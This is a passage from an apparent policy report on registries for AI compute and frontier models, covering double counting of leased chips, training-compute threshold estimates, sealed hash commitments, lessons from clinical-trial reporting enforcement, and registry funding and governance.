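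Most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes, so adding owners' reports to users' reports can count the same chips twice. At New Carlisle in early 2026, for example, Amazon and Anthropic could each have truthfully reported about a million Trainium2 chips, and adding the two reports would have given a total of about two million.

Three fields correct the invented example: a site identifier, an owner and a user.

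| Filed by | Site | Chips | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | DC-17 | 40,000 | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Cloud company | DC-17 | 60,000 | Cloud company | Developer |
| Developer | DC-17 | 60,000 | Cloud company | Developer |

The last two rows have the same site, owner and user, so software can treat them as two reports of one lease and count the chips once, for a total of 100,000. An analyst studying who owns AI chips would assign all 100,000 to the cloud company, while one studying who can train models would assign 60,000 to the developer and 40,000 to the cloud company. Both answers are correct, but adding an owner's total to a user's total would again count the leased chips twice.

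The site identifier matters because companies use different names for the same site. If the cloud company called it "Lakeside Phase 2" and the developer called it "our new training cluster", software would have no reliable way to match the two records without the identifier. As with aid payments, software should drop the developer's record only when it has found the cloud company's.

The maker's record of selling 100,000 chips is useful as a check, but adding it to the sum would count the same chips more than once and raise the total to 260,000. If the maker reports 100,000 chips and the owner only 80,000, the other 20,000 may be in transit, in storage or at a site the owner hasn't listed.

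Each lease also needs its own code, with start and end dates. Suppose the developer's lease ends in June and another company takes over the same 60,000 chips in July. Adding up every lease during the year would give 120,000 leased chips, though there were never more than 60,000 at once. Expansions can also cause double counting. Epoch AI creates a new record in its cluster database when an owner substantially upgrades a cluster, and links it to the old one. If a cluster grew from 50,000 chips to 100,000, an analyst who ignored the link would count 150,000.

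### Whether a training run crossed the threshold

Once outsiders know who used a cluster, they can estimate how much training it could have done. Suppose a developer used 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for 90 days. There are 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, so at full speed the chips would have performed

50,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

No training run keeps its chips at full speed. If this one achieved 40% of the peak, it used about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the threshold of 10²⁶ in the American state laws. At 25%, the total is 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the threshold, which the run would reach at 25.7%.

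The developer can measure utilisation from its own logs, but outsiders can't see it. Even if every other figure in the calculation were public and correct, the developer could make the model appear above or below the threshold by choosing the utilisation figure. At 25% utilisation, three more days of training would have taken the model over the threshold, so the start and end dates need checking as well.

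The other inputs can be ambiguous. Chips perform more operations per second when they use shorter, less precise numbers, and halving the length usually doubles the peak speed. Nvidia also tends to advertise speeds that assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic, and these are twice as high as most AI work can achieve. The number of chips can be unclear because Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 processors, and Epoch AI finds that industry sources often use the names loosely. A record therefore needs to state the exact chip model, the number format and whether the peak speed assumes sparsity.

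Estimating chip counts from satellite images introduces further error. If the run achieved 30% utilization, the total would be about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But if researchers had overestimated the number of chips by a factor of 1.4, the true total would be 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Outside estimates are better at ruling things out. If the developer had only 10,000 of these chips, it couldn't have exceeded 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days even at full speed. An analyst could conclude this without knowing the utilisation, but would need to be confident that the developer wasn't also using another site.

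Looking for bunching, a pile-up of values just below a threshold, is unlikely to reveal manipulated compute figures because there are too few large models. Economists who used this method to expose manipulated public contracts had thousands of contracts to study. Epoch AI counted only twelve notable models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2026, and even fewer would have been near 10²⁶.

Suppose the expected number of training runs just below the threshold is normally two, and developers' attempts to avoid the law raise it to four. An analyst who sees four runs can't conclude much, because four or more would appear by chance about one time in seven when the expected number is two. To keep the risk of a false alarm below 5%, the analyst would need to see at least six. That test would detect a real doubling of the expected number only about 21% of the time.

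That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the analyst knows both the normal pattern and the true size of each run. The analyst can only guess the normal pattern when developers keep moving to larger clusters, and uncertainty about utilisation would spread any pile-up over a wide range. But because there are so few large runs, an auditor with access to the logs could check every one.

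### Official records of who has the chips

Governments could get better information from a registry of chip owners. The maker would give each chip a permanent code and file the name of the first buyer. When the chip changed hands, the buyer and seller would both confirm the transfer, so that a seller couldn't claim to have passed on chips it had kept. Cloud companies would record large leases, and owners would report chips they had lost or scrapped.

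This would be much easier than finding data centres one at a time, because the five designers in Epoch AI's sales data account for most of the world's AI computing capacity. Some of the biggest buyers design their own chips, so they have no independent seller, but they still rely on other companies to produce them. For example, Google buys its chips from Broadcom, which could file the matching record.

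The registry could publish totals for each owner and site, updated every quarter, instead of every serial number. That would be enough to correct the double counting above and would give thieves less information about individual shipments. The registry still wouldn't show what the chips were used for. A company with 50,000 chips would have the same ownership record whether it was training a new model or answering customers' questions.

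The United States came close to requiring reports on the training itself. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed quarterly reports from companies that planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule would also have covered companies with a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, if the connections between its chips were fast enough. The government would have kept the reports confidential. BIS had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

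The cluster test would have covered some companies that the training test missed, because a company can't lower a cluster's peak speed by reporting poor utilisation. But the test had the same ambiguity about number formats. The 50,000 chips in the example have a combined peak of 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, half the proposed threshold. With numbers half as long, the cluster's peak would double and reach the threshold.

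A newer American rule requires the government to learn who uses the chips. Export controls had restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires companies to have a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions.

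The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It exempts some shipments to American-owned companies there, but the exporter must report them. Malaysia has one of the largest sites on Epoch AI's list, the 473-megawatt DayOne Nusajaya data centre. Satellite images can show how quickly such a site grows, while licence applications and exporters' reports could show whose chips are in it and, in some cases, who rents them.

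American law generally keeps export licence applications confidential, so they won't fill the gaps in the public datasets. BIS could still publish quarterly totals by country and type of chip where there are enough companies that none can be identified. Researchers could compare those totals with their own estimates to see how many chips they had missed.

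## A draft standard for sealed register entries

Auditors want exact figures because small differences can decide a case. In the earlier example of a run on 50,000 chips, three more days of training would have taken the model over the American threshold. Developers and governments have reasons not to publish such figures. Under a compromise proposed in August 2026, a company would publish a code that fixes each secret value and show the value itself only to an auditor.

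### The arguments for secrecy

Developers mostly cite trade secrets. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, explains that competitors could use a company's training dates and computation to infer its costs and its model's capabilities and likely release date. They could then change their plans to release first.

Governments worry about physical attacks on data centres. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Ukrainian drones took out three data centres owned by the Russian internet company Yandex in October 2026, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) also reports attacks in the Gulf. Russia now wants to camouflage its sites and might move some underground, according to *Russia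 wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (Cawley, 2026).

A foreign military can already see a gigawatt campus in satellite images, and a registry entry would add little to that view. The entry could reveal more about the tenant or about which building holds a particular training run, since the images show neither. Test results carry a separate risk of misuse, because a detailed report on what a model can do with pathogens or malware could help someone choose a model for an attack.

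Auditors can reply that a company will always find some reason for secrecy if nobody makes it justify each field. The European Union's data-centre reporting supports their argument, since rules from 2024 make all information about individual data centres confidential. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, found that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had proposed identical wording, which the European Commission adopted almost unchanged. The Commission rejected the accusation of copying, according to AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026). Members of the European Parliament have since asked it to drop the clause, according to Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*.

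Sources close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that it feared operators would stop reporting if the public could see each site's figures. Only about a third reported despite the promise of secrecy, though the share might have been lower without it. Kristina Irion, who teaches information law in Amsterdam, argues that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. That seems right, since a site's water use is much less sensitive than its customers' workloads.

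### Who sees what before training

The European rules already create tiers of access. As barristers at Landmark Chambers explain, the Commission sees everything, each member state sees the sites on its own territory, and the public sees totals. Belfield proposes setting access by type of information instead. The proposal builds on the Seoul commitments, in which companies agreed to give "trusted actors", such as their home governments, the details they couldn't publish.

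| Information before or during training | Main objection | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates, expected computation, expected capabilities | Competitors learn about costs and release plans | Left open, with costs and benefits to be weighed |
| Description of the training data | Competitors learn about valuable datasets | Left open |
| How the company will watch for dangerous capabilities | Could expose weaknesses to hackers | Public, if carefully worded |
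| Location, owner, energy source and computing power of the cluster | Reveals costs and could attract cyberattacks | Governments only, where full details would increase risk |
| Physical, staff and computer security | Helps attackers | Public learns whether security is sufficient; governments get the details |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Very little | Public |

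Belfield points out that companies already have all this information, so filing it would cost little compared with a frontier training run. Several fields can also be checked against each other. For example, a long run with a lot of computation and data should produce a more capable model, so a company that forecast a weak one would need to explain why.

But the scheme leaves open the fields an auditor needs most, the dates and the computation. Tiers also require the public to trust that a government received the right figure and that nobody changed it afterwards. A sealed entry addresses the problem of later changes.

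### An individual proposal with no standing

*Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026) describes a register of AI systems in which companies can seal individual fields. Lawrence John Reilly Jr., of a Florida consulting company, posted the document on 16 August 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft, named draft-reilly-aigov-00, expires on 17 February 2027.

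Reilly's draft is one person's proposal. Reilly marked it as intended for the IETF's "Standards Track", but according to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page, anyone can write a draft, and drafts have no formal status. Many drafts go no further. Aylward (2025) made another individual proposal, *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)*, in November 2025, and it expired six months later.

The text also relies on seven of Reilly's other drafts, and its sample record has eleven entries under "public", although the appendix gives a total of nine public fields. Still, its main techniques are well established. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses similar ones.

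### What the register contains

The draft defines three main roles. A deploying organisation runs an AI system and describes it. A register operator keeps the list, and can be the deploying organisation itself. A relying party, such as an auditor, regulator or customer, checks the entries.

Each deployed system gets its own record, so a company that uses one model for two purposes files two. By default, the public fields include the system's name, purpose, status and model version, whether the system processes personal data, and how closely people supervise it. The sealed fields include the types of data it uses, the regions where it runs, and references to its safety evaluations. The draft has no field for chips or computation, but software that follows it must accept extra fields, so a registry could add a sealed chip count.

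The company can later open chosen fields for one auditor. It sends a package that names the auditor and contains the values and the material needed to check them, and it signs the whole package. Reilly argues that this makes leaks traceable, but it would do so only if the leaker passed on the whole package, because the values and their proofs are the same for every recipient.

Event records then cover what happens to the system. Event types include evaluations, incidents, suspensions and changes to earlier records. A correction goes into a new entry and the old one stays, as with releases in the contracting standard.

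An evaluation event contains a hash of the test report, which could have made the false date in the Example Labs record harder to file. On the date the company gave, it hadn't finished its tests and had no final report to hash, so the hash it filed wouldn't have matched the report it later showed an auditor. To avoid this mismatch, it would have had to write a fake report in advance and keep using it.

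### Sealing a chip count by hand

A hash commitment is a short code that a company computes from a secret value and publishes so that it can later show the value hasn't changed. In a toy version that can be worked out on a calculator, the company squares a secret number, divides by 9,973 and keeps the remainder as the code.

Suppose a developer wants to seal a count of 60,000 chips. The developer squares the count to get 3,600,000,000, divides that by 9,973, and publishes the remainder, 6,298.

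A competitor can easily recover the count from this bare hash. If they guess that it is a multiple of 1,000 up to 200,000, they have only 200 values to try. Hashing 59,000 gives 4,134, 60,000 gives 6,298 and 61,000 gives 3,889. Of the 200 candidates, only 60,000 gives the published hash, 6,298, so that is the count. A better hash function wouldn't help, because the weakness is the small number of possible counts. A laptop could try every whole number up to ten million in well under a minute.

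The remedy is to add a long random string, called a salt, and keep it secret too. In the toy version, the developer picks 4,827 and writes it in front of the six-digit count:

4,827,060,000 → square, divide by 9,973, keep the remainder → 6,545

A competitor who doesn't know the salt now learns nothing useful by trying every count, because different counts can give the same result. For example, 40,000 chips with a salt of 7,420 also gives 6,545.

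That coincidence exposes a fault in the toy version, because the developer could publish 6,545 and later claim to have had only 40,000 chips. Real hash functions prevent this. SHA-256, the draft's default, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that produce the same one. The draft's formula is:

c = H(n ‖ 0 ‖ s ‖ 0 ‖ v)

Here H is the hash function, n is the field's name, s is the salt and v is the value. The zeros are separators, and ‖ denotes concatenation. Including the name stops a company from passing off the sealed value of one field as the value of another.

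The salt must have at least 128 random bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all with a single guessed chip count would take about ten billion billion years. The company must also use a new salt for every field, so that an auditor who receives one salt can't use it to guess the contents of other fields.

### How the log exposes later edits

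A company could still replace the published code with a new one. The draft puts every entry in an append-only log so that a replacement would be noticed. The operator may add entries to this log but may not remove them, and each entry includes the hash of the one before it.

The toy rule works here too. For each new entry, the operator writes the previous entry's hash in front of the new sealed code, padded to six digits, and calculates the remainder as before. The last two columns show what happens if the developer secretly changes January's count to 40,000 but keeps the same salt.

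| Filing | Sealed code | Entry hash | Code after the edit | Entry hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 6,545 | 2,990 | 8,039 | 481 |
| April | 3,117 | 3,131 | 3,117 | 3,744 |
| July | 7,208 | 9,566 | 7,208 | 6,019 |

The April and July codes are unchanged, but their entry hashes are different. Anyone who wrote down 9,566 in July can tell that somebody has altered the history, without knowing any of the chip counts.

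The outside copy is essential because the operator can recalculate the whole chain, as the table shows, and the new version will be consistent. The draft therefore requires the operator to publish the latest hash at least daily, have an outside service timestamp it, and deposit it in an independent archive. *Reilly EternaMark (REM) Protocol* (Reilly, 2026) suggests a blockchain for the timestamp and an archive that gives each document a permanent identifier. An auditor who can't confirm these outside records must not report an entry as verified. A dishonest operator could also show different logs to different readers, so readers need to compare the hashes they have received.

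### What a valid seal leaves unproved

If the developer had 60,000 chips but sealed an entry reporting 40,000 from the start, every check would pass. The commitment proves only that the developer hasn't changed its answer. Reilly writes that "Registers cannot detect a determined liar". He expects that the most likely failure is people mistaking a verified register for a well-governed system. A fixed lie is still easier to expose than one that can change, because a chip maker's sales record could contradict it years later. Reilly (2026) makes the same argument in *Verifiable Compliance Records for AI Usage Preferences* about false records of how companies use web content.

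A company could also seal two different counts for the same site and open whichever suited it. A registry would need to allow only one current count for each site and quarter, and require any replacement to identify the count it replaces.

A company could also avoid disclosing a sealed field by destroying its salt, since nobody could then open the field. The draft allows this so that companies can comply with laws on deleting personal data, but they must log the deletion and its legal basis. A chip count isn't personal data, so a compute registry should ban destroying the salt for fields of that kind.

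Sealed entries still reveal some information. A burst of suspensions suggests an incident, and a new cluster record might suggest that a training run is about to begin. Filing on fixed dates would hide most of this.

The log also can't show what a company never entered, so under the draft the operator should publish a signed completeness attestation at least every quarter. The attestation gives the scope of the register, the method used to find systems within that scope, any known gaps, and the number of active systems. A developer might state that it had listed every cluster of more than 1,000 chips that it owned or leased, and that it had found them by checking invoices. If a journalist then photographed one of the developer's clusters of that size that wasn't on the list, the photograph would contradict the signed statement.

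To find a missing cluster, Reilly recommends comparing the register with spending, network traffic and the list of applications that staff sign in to. The company holds most of those records, so an outsider would depend on other companies' filings or on satellite images. An attestation based only on what staff chose to declare is valid under the draft, but Reilly advises readers to treat it as weak evidence.

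### Ranges, delays and stated reasons

Readers can estimate a country's computing capacity from chip counts reported as ranges, but not from sealed counts, which software can't add up. If three sites each report 50,000 to 100,000 chips, the total is between 150,000 and 300,000, and competitors learn much less than they would from exact counts.

The limits of the ranges matter, though. With the chips from the earlier example, running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, a cluster would need about 32,000 chips to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. A range of 25,000 to 50,000 chips wouldn't show whether the cluster could reach it. For training computation, one range should end exactly at the legal threshold. Developers would have an incentive to report values just below the threshold, but they already do.

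Ratios are a poor substitute for ranges because an efficient site can still use large amounts of electricity and water. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) objects that the EU's planned data-centre labels give efficiency ratios instead of actual electricity and water use.

Delayed publication works best for commercial secrets that lose their value. The start date of a training run gives competitors little advantage once the model is on sale. Delay does much less to protect the location of a building that will stand for decades. It also removes one of the benefits Belfield wanted, since evaluators and public services can't prepare for a model they learn about afterwards.

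Stating a reason for each withheld field is the easiest of these measures, and the American state laws already require something similar for redactions. Under the draft, the register publishes the names of sealed fields but has no place for the reasons. A codelist of reasons would let readers count how often each company used each reason and challenge implausible ones.

A registry could start with these simpler measures and seal only the few exact values that an auditor might need later. A site's record could give a public range of 50,000 to 100,000 chips, a sealed count of 60,000, and a date for publishing the count. An auditor who opened the count early could check that it fell within the range, and everyone else could check it on the publication date. The company would have to agree to the early opening, because the draft gives auditors no right to demand one.

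## Who must publish, who checks and who pays

A good record format achieves little if publishers have no reason to file honest records. The registers and laws described so far create very different incentives:

| Register | Filing | Who checks | Who pays for the checks | If an organisation doesn't file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid data (IATI) | Mostly voluntary | Publish What You Fund | The agencies it rates | A low rank, for major government donors |
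| Contract data (OCDS) | Depends on the country | The Open Contracting Partnership's software, researchers | Mostly donors | Usually nothing |
| British algorithm register | Compulsory for central departments | Mainly the departments themselves | Taxpayers | Questions in parliament |
| Dutch algorithm register | Voluntary | Occasional researchers | Nobody regularly | Political pressure on ministries |
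| US federal AI inventories | Compulsory | Congress's auditors, from time to time | Taxpayers | A critical report |
| EU data-centre reports | Compulsory | Researchers working for the European Commission | Taxpayers | No known penalty |
| Frontier AI laws in three US states | Compulsory | State offices, plus private auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Taxpayers, and developers for the audits | Fines for large developers |
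| Companies' safety pledges | Voluntary | Non-profits and researchers | Mostly the non-profits' donors | Bad publicity |

Only the state laws carry known fines, and the oldest, California's, has been in force for less than a year. An American law on clinical trials is much older, so it is a better test of what a legal duty achieves.

### Fines that nobody has paid

Before a clinical trial starts, researchers should record in a public registry which outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year. Otherwise they could measure twenty outcomes and report only the one that looked good. If the treatment being tested did nothing and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% significance test (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

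Registering late defeats the purpose. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that researchers had registered only 64% of 1,091 trials in advance.

A registry also shows which results are missing. Since 2007, American law has required the sponsors of certain trials (the organisations legally responsible for them) to post results on a government registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of finishing data collection on the main outcome. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor that ignores a formal notice. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* reports that the maximum fine has risen with inflation from $10,000 to $14,724 per trial per day. A year of fines at that rate would total $5.4 million. But people disagreed about which trials the law covered until the government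 published detailed rules in 2016, and the first results under those rules were due in January 2018.

The main study of compliance, *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, *The Lancet*, 2020), examined all 4,209 trials that could be identified as due to report results by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and on time or late for 64%. The rate of on-time reporting had stopped improving in mid-2018.

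That is poor compliance, but the law probably still made a large difference. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that only 1.6% of the universities' trials had results on the American registry in line with World Health Organization best practice. The American law covered 4 of the 1,468 trials without results. The comparison exaggerates the law's effect, because American companies report more than universities and British researchers may have published their results elsewhere. But in the American data, sponsors posted many more results as the deadline approached, which they would have had little reason to do without a deadline.

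The FDA has barely used its powers. DeVito and colleagues estimated that it could have collected over $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but found no record of any. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists the eight, and its column for fines was empty in July 2026. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October.

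Formal notices seem to work when the FDA sends them. The campaign group UAEM calls them "highly successful in yielding compliance", but eight cases are too few to judge how well they would work on others.

According to the latest official figure, 29.6% of the trials that the law very likely covers have no reported results (FDA, 2026). The equivalent figure in 2019 was 36%, so reporting may have improved. But the two samples may differ, and the FDA didn't disclose which years it examined, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov*.

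The lawyers Wicks and Clissold say that, in their experience, results usually go unreported because of missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who was responsible. The data fits this explanation better than the one given by the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, who says that companies far too often suppress bad results. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31% reported on time, and the government has less reason than a drug company to hide a failed drug. After adjusting for other differences, the odds of reporting on time were about 12 times as high for the sponsors with the most trials as for those with the fewest. If a small sponsor had a 20% chance of meeting the deadline, a similar large one would have a chance of about 75%. Still, once a company's trial was overdue, it was more likely than other sponsors' trials to stay unreported, so some companies probably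 do hide results.

An AI registry should copy two features of the American system for registering clinical trials. Sponsors register a trial before its results are known, so outsiders know which trials should report results. The law also holds sponsors to the dates they enter, even if those dates are wrong or out of date, so an outsider can establish a breach from the public record alone. The FDA doesn't publicly track compliance, but researchers at Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science do. Their website, *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, lists each overdue trial and the fines the government could have imposed.

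Confidential fields can block this kind of checking. Whether the law covers a trial sometimes depends on whether the trial is part of an application to sell a new drug, which the registry doesn't disclose. DeVito and colleagues had to leave those trials out. Training computation similarly helps determine whether the American AI laws apply, and developers don't have to publish that either.

### When the results don't match the plan

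Researchers can post results on time without reporting what they had planned to. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked for this in every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, comparing each article with the plan the researchers had written before the trial began. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines that require researchers to report every planned outcome and disclose any changes.

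Of the 67 trials, 58 broke the guidelines. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without disclosing that these were new.

Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that plans can be wrong and that researchers sometimes have good reasons to depart from them. That's true, but COMPare counted a changed outcome as correct if the article disclosed the change. The editors also accused the project of merely looking for matching words, but two researchers read each article and a senior colleague repeated the check. The project knew of two errors among the 756 discrepancies it had reported.

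Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23:

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16, after an average of 150 days |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5, online |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2, online |

The *New England Journal* denied that it had ever required authors to follow CONSORT. It also said it lacked space for all the planned outcomes, though its articles reported an average of 2.9 new outcomes without disclosing that they were new. *JAMA* replied that errors in registry entries were more a matter for the people who run the registries. The *New England Journal* added that "any interested reader" could compare an article with its plan, but each comparison took COMPare between one and seven hours.

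The journals had a conflict of interest, since every correction was evidence that their own editors had missed something. An AI company that controlled the comments on its registry entries would have the same conflict. The registry operator should instead attach any well-documented challenge, along with the company's reply, to the entry.

Better data could also reduce the hours spent on checking. COMPare's researchers had to decide whether two differently worded descriptions referred to the same outcome. If an AI developer gave each promised test a code and reused it when reporting the result, software could list the missing and added tests in seconds.

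### Where AI differs from aid and contracting

The small number of frontier developers makes a registry easier to run. IATI can't follow up errors with all of its publishers, but the operator of an AI registry could phone a dozen companies in a day. The small number also means that one refusal can leave out much of the data. If a developer with a fifth of the computing capacity stays out, small publishers can't make up for the missing data, however many join.

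Competition makes disclosure harder for AI companies than for aid donors. An AI company that publishes next year's computing capacity helps its rivals plan, whereas a donor loses little if another donor reads its budget for Kenya. If filing is voluntary, the first company to file is alone at this disadvantage. A legal duty that starts on the same day for everyone removes most of the disadvantage, at least within one country. Rivals may also help check filings, since they have the expertise to spot implausible claims and a motive to point them out.

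A clinical trial sponsor has a year to post its results, but an AI company may replace a model within that time, and OpenAI's promise on access for outside evaluators changed in about two months. Such rapid changes make an AI registry harder to check, because an auditor may be checking figures for a cluster that has since doubled in size. They should cause less trouble for filing, since software could send most updates automatically from developers' own logs, though staff would still have to write the explanations for changed promises.

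Governments both buy from AI companies and regulate them, which makes a registry easier to start but harder to enforce. A government could refuse to buy from any company that hasn't filed, and it wouldn't need a new law to do so. But a department that relies on a model for its daily work may not want to punish the supplier.

In American medical research, the threat of losing funding hasn't ensured that researchers report results on time. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for many trials, can withhold grants from researchers who don't report, and has sent more than 300 letters about possible breaches. Even so, only about half of NIH-funded trials had results posted on time between 2019 and 2022, according to *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols*. *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov* also found that trials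 led by the NIH itself were more likely to lack required fields.

### Who could run the registry

| Operator | Main advantage | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can demand records and penalise false ones | Its government may be a customer of the companies, or want a domestic company to win |
| International body | Can use one format and one set of codes across borders | Member governments may protect their own companies |
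| Non-profit | Can criticise both companies and governments | Needs money and access, which others can withdraw |
| Industry group | Knows what data companies have and could start quickly | Its members decide how much they must disclose |

An industry group could draft a good file format, but it shouldn't decide who has complied. The medical journals endorsed a shared standard and then judged complaints about their own articles.

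IATI shows some of the problems of running a registry internationally. In 2015 five partners shared its secretariat: two UN agencies, a non-profit, Sweden and Ghana. *External Independent Evaluation of the International Aid Transparency Initiative* (Davies, 2015) found no sign of waste or duplication, but people involved complained about the cost of coordinating the five and were unsure who was responsible for what. The steering committee had also grown too large to make decisions efficiently. An international AI registry would probably make decisions even more slowly, because its members would include governments that regard each other as rivals.

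A regulator is the best choice for compulsory records, since nobody else in the table can demand a missing one. But the FDA had that power and rarely used it. Splitting the work would help, as happens with clinical trials in the United States. The National Library of Medicine reviews the quality of submitted results, the FDA can impose fines, and the Oxford researchers publish the list of overdue trials. An AI registry could do the same, provided that anyone could download the data. Outsiders could then show how many records were overdue even if the regulator did nothing.

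Public pressure alone may not achieve much. *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* reports that after UAEM contacted 39 sponsors with many overdue trials, their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, though some sponsors' compliance fell. The analysis had no comparison group, so even the small average rise may have had other causes.

### Who could pay

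Public money is the obvious way to fund a compulsory registry, which would cost little by government standards. But a government can cut the budget of a registry that embarrasses it or a favoured company. Philanthropy avoids that problem, but donors lose interest, and some potential donors own shares in AI companies. A registry that accepts donations should publish its donors' names and any such shareholdings.

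If the operator took fees from the companies it rates, it would have a reason to keep them happy. The paid version of the Aid Transparency Index has sensible safeguards, but an agency can still stop paying. In 2015, IATI depended on membership fees and voluntary contributions, and Davies reports that many people involved thought this was unsustainable. Some members didn't pay their fees. Big contributors tended to think they were buying a service, which may have made them less active in running the initiative.

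A levy is a compulsory charge that a company owes whatever the registry publishes about it. Suppose a registry costs $5 million a year and covers three companies:

| Company | Annual revenue | Equal fee | Levy of 0.01% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500 million | $1.67 million | $50,000 |
| B | $10 billion | $1.67 million | $1 million |
| C | $39.5 billion | $1.67 million | $3.95 million |

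The equal fee would cost company A 0.33% of its revenue and company C about 0.004%. The levy is fairer, but company C would pay 79% of the budget. Davies warned that charging IATI's members according to their assessed means could give some informal power over the others. To limit that power, the law could fix the rate for several years and have the tax authority collect the money, so that company C couldn't threaten to withhold it.

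A levy seems the best option for a compulsory registry. It could also pay for audits, with the registry assigning an auditor to each company. Assigning auditors would remove the main weakness of the Illinois law, which lets developers hire their own auditors. A voluntary registry can't impose a levy, so it would have to combine grants from several sources and accept that some will end.

### Whether filing costs favour large companies

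The clinical trial data supports this objection. Small sponsors were much worse at meeting the deadline, probably because they had fewer staff who knew the rules. Much of the cost of filing is fixed, since a company has to learn the format and set up its systems whether it files one record or a thousand. A complicated registry could therefore protect large AI companies from smaller competitors.

For frontier developers, though, the cost is trivial. The earlier example of a run on 50,000 chips for 90 days uses 108 million chip-hours, which would cost $216 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Two full-time employees at $200,000 each would add about 0.2% to that, and they could probably handle all the company's other filings too.

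The objection is much stronger if the registry also covers businesses that merely use AI. At two hours per record, a ten-person company with fifty uses of a language model would spend 100 hours on filing, mostly for records that would interest nobody. The registry could exempt small businesses unless they use AI for something sensitive, such as choosing tenants or diagnosing patients. A size-based exemption would tempt some companies to stay just below the limit, but that seems a smaller problem than thousands of useless records.

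Disclosure may harm a new developer more than the expense of filing does. A start-up that rents chips in someone else's data center can surprise its competitors, and a public entry would end that advantage. The largest companies don't have that advantage, because their clusters are too big to hide. Publishing a range for the start-up's compute at first and the exact figure later would reduce the harm while still requiring the start-up to file.

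Some of the help small publishers need is cheap. Lawyers Stephanie Agu and Heidi Gertner, quoted in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026), say that researchers may not know about the reporting duty or may forget the deadline, and suggest that the FDA send periodic reminders. An AI registry could automatically send a reminder to a named person at the company a month before each filing is due, with the fields already filled in from the previous filing. The company should have to confirm each value, to avoid IATI's problem with refreshed dates.

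## A worked record format and three audits

The standard below is invented for illustration. A real one would need more fields, but this one has enough to test whether records from different publishers can expose a false chip count, a late safety test or a weakened promise.

### Seven linked records

Each record has its own code and contains the codes of the records it depends on.

| Record | Identifier | Required fields | Codelists | Who else could confirm it |
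|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Legal entity identifier | Legal name, country, parent company | Role, such as developer or cloud company; reason for naming no parent | Company registers |
| Site | Code from the registry | Location, owner, total power, power for computing | Announced, contracted, installed, operating | Permit offices, satellite images |
| Compute contract | One code that both sides use | Supplier, customer, site, chip model, number of chips, start and end dates, any parent contract | Purchase or lease; contracted, delivered, installed, operating | The other side, the chip maker |
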